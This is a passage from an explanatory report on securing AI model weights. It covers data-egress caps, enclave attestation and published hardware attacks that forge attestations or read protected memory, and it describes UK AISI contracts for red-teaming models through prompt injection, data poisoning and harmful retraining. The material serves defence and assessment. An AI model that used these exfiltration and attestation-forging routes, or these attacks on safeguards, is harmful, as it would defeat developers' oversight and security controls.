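A busy public service cannot set the cap that low everywhere. If 100,000 people are receiving answers at once, and each answer takes 200 bytes a second, the service sends out 20 megabytes of text a second. A cap of 100 kilobytes a second would serve only 500 of those people. A cap high enough for all of them would let 2 terabytes out in about 28 hours. Images and files need more capacity, and so does sending a new model to another data centre.

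The developer can set different caps on outgoing data for different routes. Research machines and the main weight store can have very low caps. The route from the model to its customers needs more capacity, but the developer can restrict it to the model's answers and watch for unusual volumes. The developer can approve exceptions for large planned transfers, though an attacker may try to imitate or abuse them.

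For researchers who run their own code on the weights, RAND gives the example of limiting total output to less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year. It also suggests a monthly quota of one gigabyte per researcher and a limit of, for example, 50 accounts. If all 50 researchers used their full quota, 600 gigabytes would leave each year, which is 30 percent of a 2-terabyte model and far above the 1 percent limit. An assessor therefore needs to add up all the quotas as well as check each one.

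RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them incredibly useful and thought they would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. The limits don't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, and they offer little protection for know-how or passwords, which take up almost no space. They also don't prevent someone from copying the model through its answers. RAND adds that the approach may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

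In May 2025, Anthropic described its caps on outgoing data as preliminary and expected eventually to make them low enough that a thief would struggle to finish stealing the weights before being noticed, even after compromising much of the company's network. The work had already required Anthropic to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which helped it detect other problems. Its February 2026 list still includes the caps but gives no rates, so outsiders cannot tell how long they would delay a thief.

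### How an assessor would check

A system's settings show an assessor how a control should work today. Logs show what happened over a longer period, and a supervised exercise tests both the control and the people who respond to it. Exercises should use dummy files, because moving the real weights would put them at risk. The table lists suggested evidence for each control.

| Control | Settings | Logs and other records | Supervised exercise |
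|---|---|---|---|
| Few copies | Approved locations and storage permissions | Results of searches for stray copies | Put a dummy weight file in the wrong place and see whether staff find it |
| Encryption | Encryption status, who can use the keys | Recent uses of the keys | Try to read an encrypted dummy file without the key |
| Limited access | Every person and program with permission | Logins compared with current jobs | Try a test account on an unapproved device |
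| Second approval | Approval rules, including emergency routes | A sample of requests and their reasons | Request access without a good reason |
| Approved software | The approved list and its exceptions | Programs the system blocked | Run a harmless unapproved program |
| Supplier checks | What each supplier can reach | Suppliers' audits and closed accounts | Use a supplier's test account as if someone had stolen it |
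| Insider measures | Which staff and systems the monitoring covers | How the team handled earlier alerts | Have an authorised employee try to copy dummy weights |
| Logging | What the system records and who can switch it off | Unexplained gaps | Disable a test log and see whether anyone notices |
| Outgoing-data limits | The cap on each route and who can raise it | Months of traffic, approved exceptions | Send dummy data above and just below the cap, and time the response |

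The assessor should choose the samples, since a developer choosing its own can leave out unfavorable ones. The ASL-3 standard calls for sample-based audits of whether controls work, and for regular tests by well-known independent red teamers. Anthropic says that outside audits of its initial design led to important suggestions for improvement, but its 2025 account does not describe them.

Readers of the public reports get much less information. In August 2026 Anthropic again listed ten main controls, and according to ai.rud.is it removed caveats about six of them from the public version without saying which six. Hiding weaknesses from thieves is reasonable, but it also means customers can't tell which controls have significant exceptions.

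### What the controls cost

In 2025, Anthropic said its new rules for changing code had not significantly slowed its engineers, though it gave no measurements. About 5.2 percent of its employees worked on security or related jobs, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent it had expected to need.

Stricter controls would probably make researchers' work harder. Much of the popular software for debugging models or studying how they work internally needs full access to the weights, so none of RAND's restricted services would support it. Researchers would have to rewrite their tools or take their work to the isolated room. RAND also wants security staff to review sensitive actions before they happen and concedes this may cause significant delays.

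In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By 19 October, it had built prototypes and run work in them to measure the loss of productivity. It planned to move some systems that run models into isolated environments soon, but had put less effort into corresponding physical security. Its public update includes no figure for the lost productivity, which is what other developers would most need to know.

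### Which attackers a developer leaves out

Anthropic changed the scope of ASL-3 on 14 May 2025, about a week before it announced that the ASL-3 protections were in place. Its policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders". It defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic described this as a minor revision.

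Critics objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the requirement just before having to meet it, and that outsiders could not tell how many people the exclusion covered. Some readers had assumed 50 to 100, while one reading of the definition would include 2,000 to 3,000. The objection is strong, because an employee who can request access is better placed to steal the weights than one who can't. The second approval and the outgoing-data cap still apply to these people, but Anthropic no longer promises that its defences will stop them.

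*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that ASL-3 is supposed to withstand corporate espionage teams, and argues that this must include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all offer Claude on their own clouds. Anthropic requires equivalent controls from its partners, but a provider's own staff may run many of those controls. There is no public evidence that any provider has tried to take the weights, so the dispute is about whether Anthropic can support its claim to meet ASL-3.

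Anthropic has changed its reason for excluding state attackers. In 2025, it excluded state programmes that specifically target it because it expected tests to confirm that the model would not make those programmes much more dangerous. In February 2026, it wrote that stopping such attackers and sophisticated insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The later explanation is more candid, and it means that readers can infer little from the exclusion about how much harm those attackers could do with the weights.

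The February rewrite of the policy also dropped fixed lists of required controls, which Anthropic had found "overly rigid". A fixed list can force a company to keep a measure that no longer helps, but it gives an assessor something definite to check. Anthropic said the old policy had pushed it to develop stronger safeguards, although some of its other hopes for the policy had not worked out. It now publishes a roadmap of security goals that it can revise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that these are public goals and not commitments.

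The current roadmap aims for a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. In October 2026 Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and for the machines it runs there, as it builds more of its own. Anthropic argued in its August report that as developers check customers more carefully and make distillation harder, stealing weights becomes relatively more attractive to anyone who wants a model without safeguards.

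## Protecting weights while the model is running

Stored weights can stay encrypted, but running a model requires direct access to them, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains. Someone who controls the machine's operating system could therefore copy the weights from its memory.

Computers can calculate with data that stays encrypted, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) puts the slowdown at up to 10,000 times. Confidential computing is more practical because the chips work on decrypted weights, which the hardware hides from other software.

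### From starting the machine to answering a request

The hardware sets aside a protected environment, often called an enclave, whose memory even the operating system can't read. The enclave receives the key to the weights only after proving what software it is running:

1. As the machine starts, a security chip computes a fingerprint of each piece of software that loads. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint.
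2. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the fingerprints and a temporary public key, which the enclave has just created.
3. A separate key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of approved software.
4. If everything matches, the key service uses the temporary key to encrypt the weights' key, so that only this enclave can open it.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights in protected memory and loads them onto the accelerator, the specialised chip that does most of the calculation.
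6. The model answers requests. The answers leave the enclave, but the weights stay inside.

An intruder who takes over the operating system still gets only encrypted weights. If the intruder replaces the enclave's software, its fingerprint changes and the key service does not release the key.

Protecting the weights while the model is running depends on the software as well as the hardware. The hardware stops outsiders from looking into the enclave, but it doesn't stop the program inside from sending the weights out. Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is safe, so someone has to review the code beforehand. Distillation, which trains another model on this one's answers, also remains possible because those answers have to leave the enclave.

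The developer still has to trust several parties. The chipmakers must have designed the protection correctly and kept their signing keys secret. The people who write and build the enclave program must not leave a way for the weights to get out, and anyone who can change the key service's rules could release the key to other software. The developer also relies on whoever guards the building, because researchers showed in 2025 that an attacker with physical access and cheap equipment can defeat the protection.

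### The Anthropic and Pattern Labs design

In June 2025, Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic published a white paper that sets out design principles for a system shared by three parties that don't trust one another: the model's owner, the customer, and the company that provides the machines. The design has three components.

The *inference service* contains the enclave, where a small program called the loader decrypts the weights, runs the model and returns the answers. The loader contains no secrets and can work with many different models, so it rarely needs to change and all three parties can inspect its code.

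The *model provisioning procedure* encrypts the finished weights before they go into ordinary storage. It also determines where the key is kept, which strongly affects who could steal the weights.

| Where the key is | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service | Convenient, and may already support attestation | The provider, or an intruder with the developer's administrator account, could change the rules and decrypt the weights |
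| A machine the developer owns | An intruder in the cloud account cannot change the rules | The developer must build the service securely and protect its connection to the cloud |
| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves protected memory | Difficult to build, partly because some enclaves have no permanent storage |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require the third option. For especially dangerous models, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when the enclave needs to decrypt the weights.

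The *build environment* turns the loader's source code into the program that the enclave runs. An intruder here could add malicious code before anyone records the approved fingerprint, and attestation would then confirm the malicious version. To address this, the white paper prefers a reproducible build, in which each party builds the program separately and checks that the results are identical.

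In the threat model, the attacker controls everything outside the enclave, including the host machine, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the remaining risks into two groups. *Systemic risks* come from the technology itself, such as faulty or sabotaged chips, stolen signing keys and broken encryption. *Introduced risks* come from how a developer builds and runs the system. For example, the key service might release the key to an enclave in debugging mode, which outsiders can observe, or to an old enclave version with a known flaw. A thief could also keep a stolen encrypted file until someone finds a way to decrypt it.

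An outside assessor can test many of the introduced risks without touching the real weights, for instance by checking whether the key service refuses an outdated loader. The systemic risks are much harder to assess. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) studied the confidential computing features of Nvidia's H100 accelerator. They had to infer much of the design from patents, public code and the chip's communications, because Nvidia has published few details. A security firm on a contract of a few weeks would probably have to accept most of the chipmaker's claims about these features without verifying them.

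The white paper covers only running a model, not training or the connections between accelerators. It also warns that an insecure backup could make all this protection useless.

Anthropic's plans covered less than the full threat model. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* described a loader on a separate virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) that would accept only programs reviewed by several engineers. Engineers could then change most of the customer-serving system often without putting the weights at risk. The features for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator were not yet well established, so Anthropic would rely on its cloud providers to protect the buildings and the hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines. The design would therefore protect the weights better against an intruder in Anthropic's serving software than against a dishonest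 cloud provider.

Anthropic called this early research. It was also considering having the loader itself limit outgoing data and run the model only after a safety classifier had approved the request. Requiring approval could make the classifier harder to bypass, since an intruder who controlled the serving software would still need the classifier's signature.

### What the hardware supports

Several processors can create enclaves. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud services based on this kind of protection. Large models also need protected accelerators, which Nvidia has offered since its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The accelerator's protection works only with a protected virtual machine on the main processor.

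Sources disagree on whether weights are encrypted in the accelerator's memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, say they are. Gu and colleagues state that data must be readable there while the chip works, and *CloakLM* (2026) explains that both Hopper and the newer Blackwell generation control which code may read this memory but do not encrypt its contents. Speed measurements fit unencrypted memory better, because encryption should slow every calculation and researchers have found almost no slowdown inside the accelerator. If so, an attacker who got past the access controls would find usable weights.

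The largest models must be split across many accelerators. Blackwell can encrypt the traffic between accelerators in one machine, but *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found that a cloud customer renting several linked accelerators could not verify the software that controls the switch between them. The customer has to trust the host to run that software correctly.

### How much speed it costs

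Confidential computing hardly slows the calculation itself. Yin and Wang found that a standard calculation on Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell accelerator, ran at 99.8 percent of its normal speed. The slowdown comes mainly from encrypting data and commands that pass between chips. Each transfer from the main processor to the accelerator adds a fixed delay, so software that makes many small transfers slows down most.

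| Study | Hardware | Task | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Nvidia H100 | Running a model | 4–8% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Intel processors only | Running a model | Usually under 10% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Nvidia B200 | Running a model, good settings | About 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Nvidia B200 | Running a model, standard software | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight Nvidia B200s | Training a model | 10–13% |
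| Yin and Wang | Nvidia B300 | Running a model | 13–27% |

The range is wide mostly because software settings and the type of work vary. In one test, Yin and Wang recovered 57 percent of the lost speed by changing one scheduling option. They also cut the time to load a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 seconds to 8.4. A developer that loses 3 percent of its throughput needs about 3 percent more chips to serve the same customers, but one that loses 27 percent needs about 37 percent more. Developers who want the protection therefore have a strong reason to pay for engineering work that reduces the slowdown.

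The two Blackwell studies come from Confidential.ai and Phala, both companies in the confidential computing business. Asad and Grunseid compared protected and unprotected runs on the same machine, while many of Yin and Wang's B300 figures come from single runs. Neither study tested a service spread over several machines, and a developer of very large models would need those results. Asad and Grunseid also assumed the system was secure, so the low overhead they measured is not evidence that the protection works.

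### Protecting weights or customer data

Most services that companies describe publicly use confidential computing to protect customers' data. These include Meta's and Google's private AI services, which outside firms assessed in 2025, and a product from Cohere, a Canadian developer. Cohere's *Security Model* states that the cloud company, the model's provider and Cohere should all be unable to read customers' prompts or answers.

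A service that uses an enclave to prove to customers that nobody else can read their messages does not necessarily prevent the developer's model weights from being copied. The same enclave can also protect the weights, but only if they arrive encrypted and no unprotected copies exist elsewhere.

Anthropic gave the security of its weights as one of two reasons for its research, but it published only a sketch. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open system for confidential AI services, points out that Anthropic's white paper did not come with a deployable version. Nvidia has proposed a design in which a developer installs its model on a customer's premises and keeps exclusive control of the weights, so that banks or hospitals could use a closed model without sending their data away. The commentary *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* estimates a chance of about 70 percent that both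 OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027, and argues that the same systems could protect weights.

In a developer's own data centre, an enclave mainly protects the weights from hackers and dishonest staff. On a customer's premises, it has to protect them from the customer, who owns the building and can open the machine.

### Attacks on protected memory

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that relied on physical access to a server. The first, Battering RAM, was published on 30 September. A team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built a device that passed the machine's checks at startup and later let them corrupt or replay protected memory, according to The Hacker News' *New $50 Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Cloud Security Protections* (2025). Another attack, WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, broke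 the secrecy of Intel's SGX with equipment that cost about $1,000, The Hacker News (2025) reported.

In late October, some of the WireTap researchers and others disclosed *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), which extended this type of attack to the newer memory in current servers. Their setup cost less than $1,000, while an earlier study had put the cost of a comparable one at about $170,000. They attacked an Intel machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date and extracted the secret keys it used to sign attestations. With those keys, they could produce false attestations for software that had no protection. They also passed Nvidia's checks by presenting an attestation from a different computer.

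None of these teams stole a developer's weights. But forged attestations threaten weights directly, because the key service releases the key based on them. If the service accepts attestations from any genuine Intel processor, an attacker might not need to enter the developer's data centre, since a compromised processor elsewhere could be enough. The outside reviews of WhatsApp's system had raised the same concern months earlier.

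Two later attacks needed no physical access.

| Attack | Made public | Protection defeated | Access needed | Chipmaker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Physical, with a $50 device | Intel: out of scope, though a feature of newer chips can help |
| WireTap | October 2025 | Intel SGX | Physical, with $1,000 of equipment | Intel: out of scope |
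| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Nvidia's attestation | Physical, with under $1,000 of equipment | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software | AMD: firmware updates |
| TDXRay | 2026 | Intel TDX, for customers' prompts | Control of the host's software | Intel's threat model excludes this type of leak |

Fabricked, discovered by researchers at ETH Zurich, is the more serious of the two for weights. With it, a dishonest cloud provider could forge attestations, and Tom's Hardware reports that the provider could also read and change all of a protected virtual machine's memory. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) rates the flaw as medium severity and records no loss of confidentiality, so someone reading only the bulletin might not realise that secrets were at risk. AMD released updates for its main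 server processors in November and December 2025, months before it published the bulletin. AMD also lists the version numbers that an updated machine should report, so a key service can refuse machines that lack the fix.

In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) recovered customers' prompts, but not the model weights, by observing how the protected machine used its memory, without decrypting anything. The leak happened on the main processor before the text reached the model, so protecting the accelerator would not have helped. The researchers warned Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others in November 2025, and showed that changing the software that prepares the text could prevent the leak with an acceptable slowdown.

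### Whether physical attacks are "out of scope"

Intel and AMD did not dispute that the physical attacks worked. Intel (2025) replied that its memory encryption offers only limited protection against someone with physical access, as it had stated in 2021, and that customers should understand who controls the machines they trust. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announces no fixes for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. Existing Intel chips may not be fixable by an update, since Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not correct the memory encryption that way.

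The chipmakers' position is reasonable for a data centre with guards, locked racks and staff who work in pairs. It is much weaker for a machine on a customer's premises, where the customer may have the time and motive to attack it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also note that RAND's requirements for enclaves at SL4 and SL5 include protection against physical attacks, which Intel and AMD explicitly do not promise. A developer that wants to reach those levels therefore can't rely on the chipmaker's confidential computing feature alone.

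RAND's 2024 scores may also need revising. RAND gave every attacker short of a state at most a 20 percent chance of defeating hardware protection, but an amateur could now afford the equipment. Reaching the machine and carrying out the attack unnoticed would still be difficult.

Accelerator memory is probably harder to attack in this way because it is inside the same package as the chip. Gu and colleagues consider probing it technically difficult and likely to destroy the chip. This protects weights already loaded, but it doesn't help if a forged attestation causes the key service to send the key to the wrong machine.

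The most practical remedy is to release keys only to processors on an approved list, in places the developer trusts. Chuang and colleagues report that some services had begun to adopt such lists or to verify where a machine is. A developer with its own data centres could restrict keys this way fairly easily, because it already knows which processors it bought. The list wouldn't stop an attacker who tampered with one of the approved machines.

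### Work on stronger hardware

Chipmakers could protect more than they do now. AMD issued fixes for another flaw that required physical access, even though AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* places the flaw outside the same threat model. Memory encryption is harder to improve. Chuang and colleagues explain that chipmakers dropped some older protections from server processors so that the processors could encrypt up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes, and that restoring those protections for that much memory needs more research.

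*CloakLM* proposes disguising how the weights are arranged in the accelerator's memory, so that a stolen copy of the memory would be less useful. Intel (2026) promotes its TDX Connect feature as "end-to-end protection" for AI, which is the company's own description rather than an independent test result. Anthropic has urged all accelerator designers to build in confidential computing, because a chip that can attest to its own state would reduce the number of other components that must be trusted.

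The UK government has begun to support this research. Its call for information, *Secure AI infrastructure* (29 January 2026), announced a joint programme between AISI, the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The call named eight possible research areas. Several address weaknesses described above, including confidential computing that leaks less information, attestation that covers the weights as well as the software, and monitoring of the fast connections between accelerators. Others, such as preventing people from working out a model's weights from its answers, go beyond confidential computing.

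The UK government offered no funding or contracts through the call. It asked companies and researchers how mature their ideas were, how much they would reduce speed, and which ones could be added to existing data centres. The trade association techUK scheduled a *Member roundtable* (2026) on the subject for 17 February, and responses were due by the end of that month. The government planned to use the responses to choose research priorities and design technical pilots, in which it would compare approaches under controlled conditions. These pilots could be particularly useful if chipmakers gave the testers access to unpublished designs, since independent researchers have had to work out much of Nvidia's system without them.

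## How firms and government AI bodies work together

A government can ask for research ideas without paying for them, as the UK did in its call on secure AI hardware. To test models for months at a time, the UK hires firms that know how to attack them and signs voluntary agreements with developers for access. It also takes part in a research partnership with universities and industry.

### What governments buy and what they keep

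The UK's first team for testing advanced models was the Foundation Model Taskforce, which was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023 and became AISI two months later. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that a neutral third party should develop the tests, because AI companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework".

The government had almost nobody who could assess the security of foundation models. The department that housed the Frontier AI Taskforce employed about 1,500 civil servants, and in June 2023 only one of them was a frontier AI researcher. Eleven weeks later the team had more than 50 years of combined experience, equivalent to about ten people with five years each, but it had to cover biology and many other subjects as well as cyberattack. A security firm could immediately supply a working team and methods it had already developed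 for other clients.

In October 2024, AISI awarded an organisation called Smarter Society a £2.3 million contract to administer a fund for outside evaluations. AISI wanted to "massively increase the number of evaluations" it could run, according to the notice on Contracts Finder (2025), a UK government register of contracts.

The government itself decides which dangers matter most, and it has secret intelligence to help. The Taskforce's advisory board included the director of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. AISI says its partnerships, including those with the NCSC and the national security community, give it insight into existing threats. A firm can show that an attack works, but intelligence officials are more likely to know whether a hostile group is trying anything similar.

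AISI paid Faculty, a British AI company, £298,630 to map the attack surfaces, attack vectors and safeguards of selected closed AI systems, according to Contracts Finder (2024). AISI planned to use this information in its own threat models and judge the risk itself.

Contractors may still handle some sensitive material. *Order Form* (2025), a contract between the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and RAND Europe for work on the risks of AI in critical infrastructure, is marked "Official-Sensitive". This marking means the document needs careful handling, but it falls within the lowest of the UK's three classification levels.

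### Trail of Bits and the Frontier AI Taskforce

On 7 September 2023, the Taskforce announced a collaboration with Trail of Bits to understand the risks where cybersecurity and frontier AI meet. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in evaluating safety-critical software, would lead the work. She had led the safety evaluation of Codex, a code-writing model, at OpenAI.

Trail of Bits had already been working for the Taskforce for several weeks. Its first contract, worth £164,700, ran from 24 July to 21 August (Contracts Finder, 2023). A two-week contract for £88,000 began on 4 September (Contracts Finder, 2023), and a third, for £406,100, ran from 18 September to 30 October (Contracts Finder, 2023). The three contracts were worth £658,800 for 12 weeks of work, or about £55,000 a week. All three notices describe the task as developing "structured foundation evaluations around cyber capabilities".

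The Taskforce used several short contracts, which let it start quickly and decide every few weeks whether to continue. The last contract ended two days before the UK opened its AI Safety Summit, so officials probably wanted the work ready for it.

The government awarded the third contract without competition. Find Tender's *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023) states that only Trail of Bits could supply the services "owing to technical reasons", but does not explain those reasons. The claim may well have been true in 2023, when few firms had tested frontier models for cyber skills, but outsiders cannot check it, and the government used the same wording for several other suppliers over the next few months.

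Neither side appears to have published the tests or their results. DSIT's *Framework Award Form* (2023) allows an extension of up to four weeks but does not mention findings, and the department redacted the prices. The government was evidently satisfied enough with the collaboration to hire the firm again. Find Tender's *AI Safety Guardrails Evaluation* (2024) records that Trail of Bits won another uncontested contract in January 2024, worth £255,600, to evaluate AI "guardrails".

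### The Pattern Labs contract of 2024

Pattern Labs, now Irregular, also started with a small job. From February to April 2024 it did cyber evaluation, safeguards analysis and advisory work for AISI. The contract was originally worth £195,434, and an amendment raised this by half, to £293,151 (Contracts Finder, 2024). Again, there was only one bidder, and Find Tender's *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work* (2024) states that no other firm could do the work.

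The better-known contract began on 17 September 2024. Contracts Finder (2024) puts its value at £459,875, and PublicTechnology, a news site about the UK public sector, describes many of its terms.

The contract ran for six months, and AISI could approve up to three more. The notice gives an end date nine months after the start. If the published value covers all nine months, the price was about £51,000 a month, slightly less than Trail of Bits received each week in 2023. The notices don't give the number of staff, so this comparison can't show which firm was better value.

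In the first month, Pattern Labs had to agree the precise requirements with AISI's safeguards researchers, then write a plan for discovering attacks and delivering results. AISI therefore did not have to specify every test before signing, which would have been difficult because new models appear every few months.

A research team from Pattern Labs met an AISI researcher once a week to report progress and receive feedback. The researcher could redirect the team if a line of attack produced no results. The meetings also gave AISI's staff a chance to learn the firm's methods, which they would need to continue the work themselves.

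After the first month, the firm had to supply advice, reports, code and datasets continuously. The code would carry out new attacks and test the corresponding protections. The datasets would contain requests that a model should refuse, such as requests for malicious code or illegal images. AISI could use each attack as soon as it arrived, rather than waiting for a report at the end as the client does in an ordinary security assessment. However, a contract without a fixed final product makes it harder to judge whether the firm has done enough.

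The attacks had to resemble likely real-world attacks. Examples included prompt injection, either directly or through material the model reads, data poisoning, and retraining a model for harmful purposes. The targets included Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama 2 and the OpenAI system behind ChatGPT.

Pattern Labs could do much of this work without special permission from a developer. An ordinary customer can try prompt injection, and retraining requires either downloadable weights, which Llama 2 had, or a developer's customisation service. Llama 2 was more than a year old when the contract began, so officials may have written the requirements long before they signed it.

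The contract covered attackers who use a model to help commit serious crimes, including the development of chemical or biological weapons, cybercrime, fraud and election interference. It left out attacks meant to interrupt a service or steal users' data. Theft of weights does not appear in the reported terms either, although Pattern Labs offered on its website at the time to protect AI companies' work from theft as well as misuse. These limits suited a team that studied safeguards, but the contract therefore addressed only the first of the three questions in AI security, which is whether someone can attack or misuse the model.

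### Rethink Priorities and the larger contracts

The research organisation Rethink Priorities has done three evaluation jobs for the department, each much larger than the one before. The first, in February 2024, was an uncontested contract worth about £155,000 to write sets of tasks for testing AI systems (Find Tender, *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’) to use in the evaluation of AI*, 2024). For the second, which began that December, it built private capture-the-flag tasks for £545,000 (Contracts Finder, 2025).

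The third contract, signed on 1 July 2025, covers research and evaluations on the cyber and autonomous capabilities of foundation models. Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) gives an initial estimate of £2.5 million and a total value of £5 million. It lists no options to extend the work and gives no reason why the total is twice the estimate.

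This time the department received 18 tenders, 13 of them from small or medium-sized businesses. It gave quality a weight of 70 percent, price 20 percent and social value (wider public benefits, such as training or local jobs) 10 percent. If the department scored each criterion out of 100, a bidder ten points behind on quality would have needed to score 35 points higher on price alone to catch up. Favouring quality over price is sensible when a badly designed test could make a dangerous model look safe.

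The table lists the main published awards for which dates are available.

| Supplier | Work | Period | Value | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | Cyber capability tests (three contracts) | July–October 2023 | £658,800 | No competition for the third |
| Trail of Bits | Evaluation of guardrails | From January 2024 | £255,600 | No competition |
| Pattern Labs | Cyber tests, safeguards, advice | February–April 2024 | £293,151 | No competition |
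| Rethink Priorities | Sets of test tasks | From February 2024 | £155,012 | No competition |
| Pattern Labs | New attacks and protections | September 2024–June 2025 | £459,875 | Approved list |
| Smarter Society | Running the evaluation fund | October 2024–March 2025 | £2.3 million | Approved list |
| Faculty | Mapping closed systems | November 2024–March 2025 | £298,630 | Approved list |
| Rethink Priorities | Private capture-the-flag tasks | December 2024–September 2025 | £545,000 | Approved list |
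| Rethink Priorities | Cyber and autonomy evaluations | From July 2025 | £5 million | Approved list, 18 tenders |
| RAND Europe | AI risks in critical infrastructure | January–July 2026 | £348,959 | Approved list |

The value of RAND Europe's contract comes from Contracts Finder (2026). "Approved list" means the department bought from suppliers that had already qualified to sell AI services to the government. It can hold a small competition among them or buy directly from one, and most of the notices do not specify which it did.

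An undated notice copied by the tender-tracking company Stotles, *aisi dsit offensive cyber capability and agent safeguards measurement*, describes another award, in which the security firm Gray Swan received £440,000 to build non-public capture-the-flag tasks, an end-to-end simulated attack, and tests of how well AI agents' safeguards resist attackers. AISI reports in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that a joint red-teaming exercise on agents, part of its wider work with the firm, found 62,000 vulnerabilities.

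After early 2024, the department seems to have relied less on the argument that only one firm could do the work. Early contractors still had an advantage, because they could learn what AISI wanted and cite their earlier work in later bids. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* lists nine initial Taskforce partners, including Trail of Bits, Faculty and RAND, all of which appear in the table (RAND through its European arm).

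Formal procurement can also be slow. For both the Pattern Labs contract of September 2024 and Rethink Priorities' capture-the-flag contract, work started 103 days after the closing date. Pattern Labs' previous contract had ended in April, which left a gap of almost five months between its two published contracts. Long delays are not inevitable, since Smarter Society started work only 12 days after its closing date.

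Relying on a supplier for too long leaves a government body with little power to bargain or to change supplier. In June 2026 the department gave Avella Security a short-term contract to continue providing specialist security and programme support inside AISI. According to Find Tender's *DSIT Continuation of Security Support Services* (2026), the work required "immediate continuity of delivery".

### Ownership, secrecy and ending a contract

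DSIT's *Order Form* (2024), the signed form for the capture-the-flag work, required weekly meetings, especially in the early stages, and treated missing two agreed milestones in one month as critical. It also named a subcontractor, Crystal Peak. A government that hires a contractor may therefore also depend on the subcontractor's skill and security.

The form incorporates the government's standard terms for suppliers on its approved AI list. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Order Form* (2024), for an unrelated project, contains the full text of the same version. A department can change the terms in an individual contract, but they show what a firm normally agrees to.

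Under the standard terms, each side keeps what it owned before the contract. The government gets a permanent right to use and change any of the firm's existing material that it needs for the results. It also owns everything new that the firm creates under the contract, and the firm may use this work only to fulfil the contract. A company that writes hacking tasks for AISI therefore cannot sell the same tasks to OpenAI without permission, though it can keep selling the tools it already had.

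Each side must protect the other's confidential information. The government may share the firm's information with other central government bodies, and may disclose it when reasonably necessary for its public functions. The firm may not publicise the contract without written consent. The government decides what contract information to release under transparency rules, and under the terms its decision "does not need to be reasonable".

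These rules help keep tests useful, since published tasks could end up in training data. But the rules also prevent a firm from telling the public about weak tests or a worrying result that the government prefers to keep secret. RAND Europe's contract treats the technical bid as commercially sensitive until the contract ends, so outsiders may not be able to see how RAND Europe proposed to do the work.

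AISI can also have its methods checked without making them public. In October 2025 it hired SaferAI, an organisation based in Paris, for £63,542.92 to review how AISI assesses risk. Find Tender's *Justification* (2025) records only one tender.

Even basic facts about a contract may come out late. The department published its notice for the capture-the-flag work on 2 October 2025, two days after the contract's end date. It published the notice for the evaluation fund a week later, more than six months after that contract ended.

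The standard terms also make it much easier for the government to end a contract than for the firm. The government can end one with 90 days' notice without giving a reason, or immediately if there is a serious failure or the firm embarrasses it. The firm can normally end one only if the government fails to pay a substantial undisputed bill after a reminder.

Rethink Priorities had better terms for its capture-the-flag work. Contracting delays had pushed part of the work into the next financial year, for which the department had no confirmed budget, so the department added a break clause that let either side end the contract on 31 March 2025 with one month's notice. The contract was due to expire in June, but the award notice gives an end date of 30 September, so neither side seems to have used the clause. The clause still shows how an annual budget can interrupt a technical project.

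### Voluntary agreements with developers

AISI can buy labour and tools from security firms, but it depends on agreements with developers for access to their unreleased models.

Google DeepMind has let AISI test its most capable models since AISI began in November 2023. In December 2025 the two signed a memorandum of understanding that extends their work beyond testing to basic research, according to *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025). Google DeepMind will share models, data and ideas, and the two will publish some work together. The research will cover monitoring a model's reasoning, AI's social and emotional effects, and its effects on the economy. None of these areas is mainly about cyberattack or weight theft, so the memorandum adds little directly to security assessment, though better monitoring of reasoning could help assessors who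 test agents.

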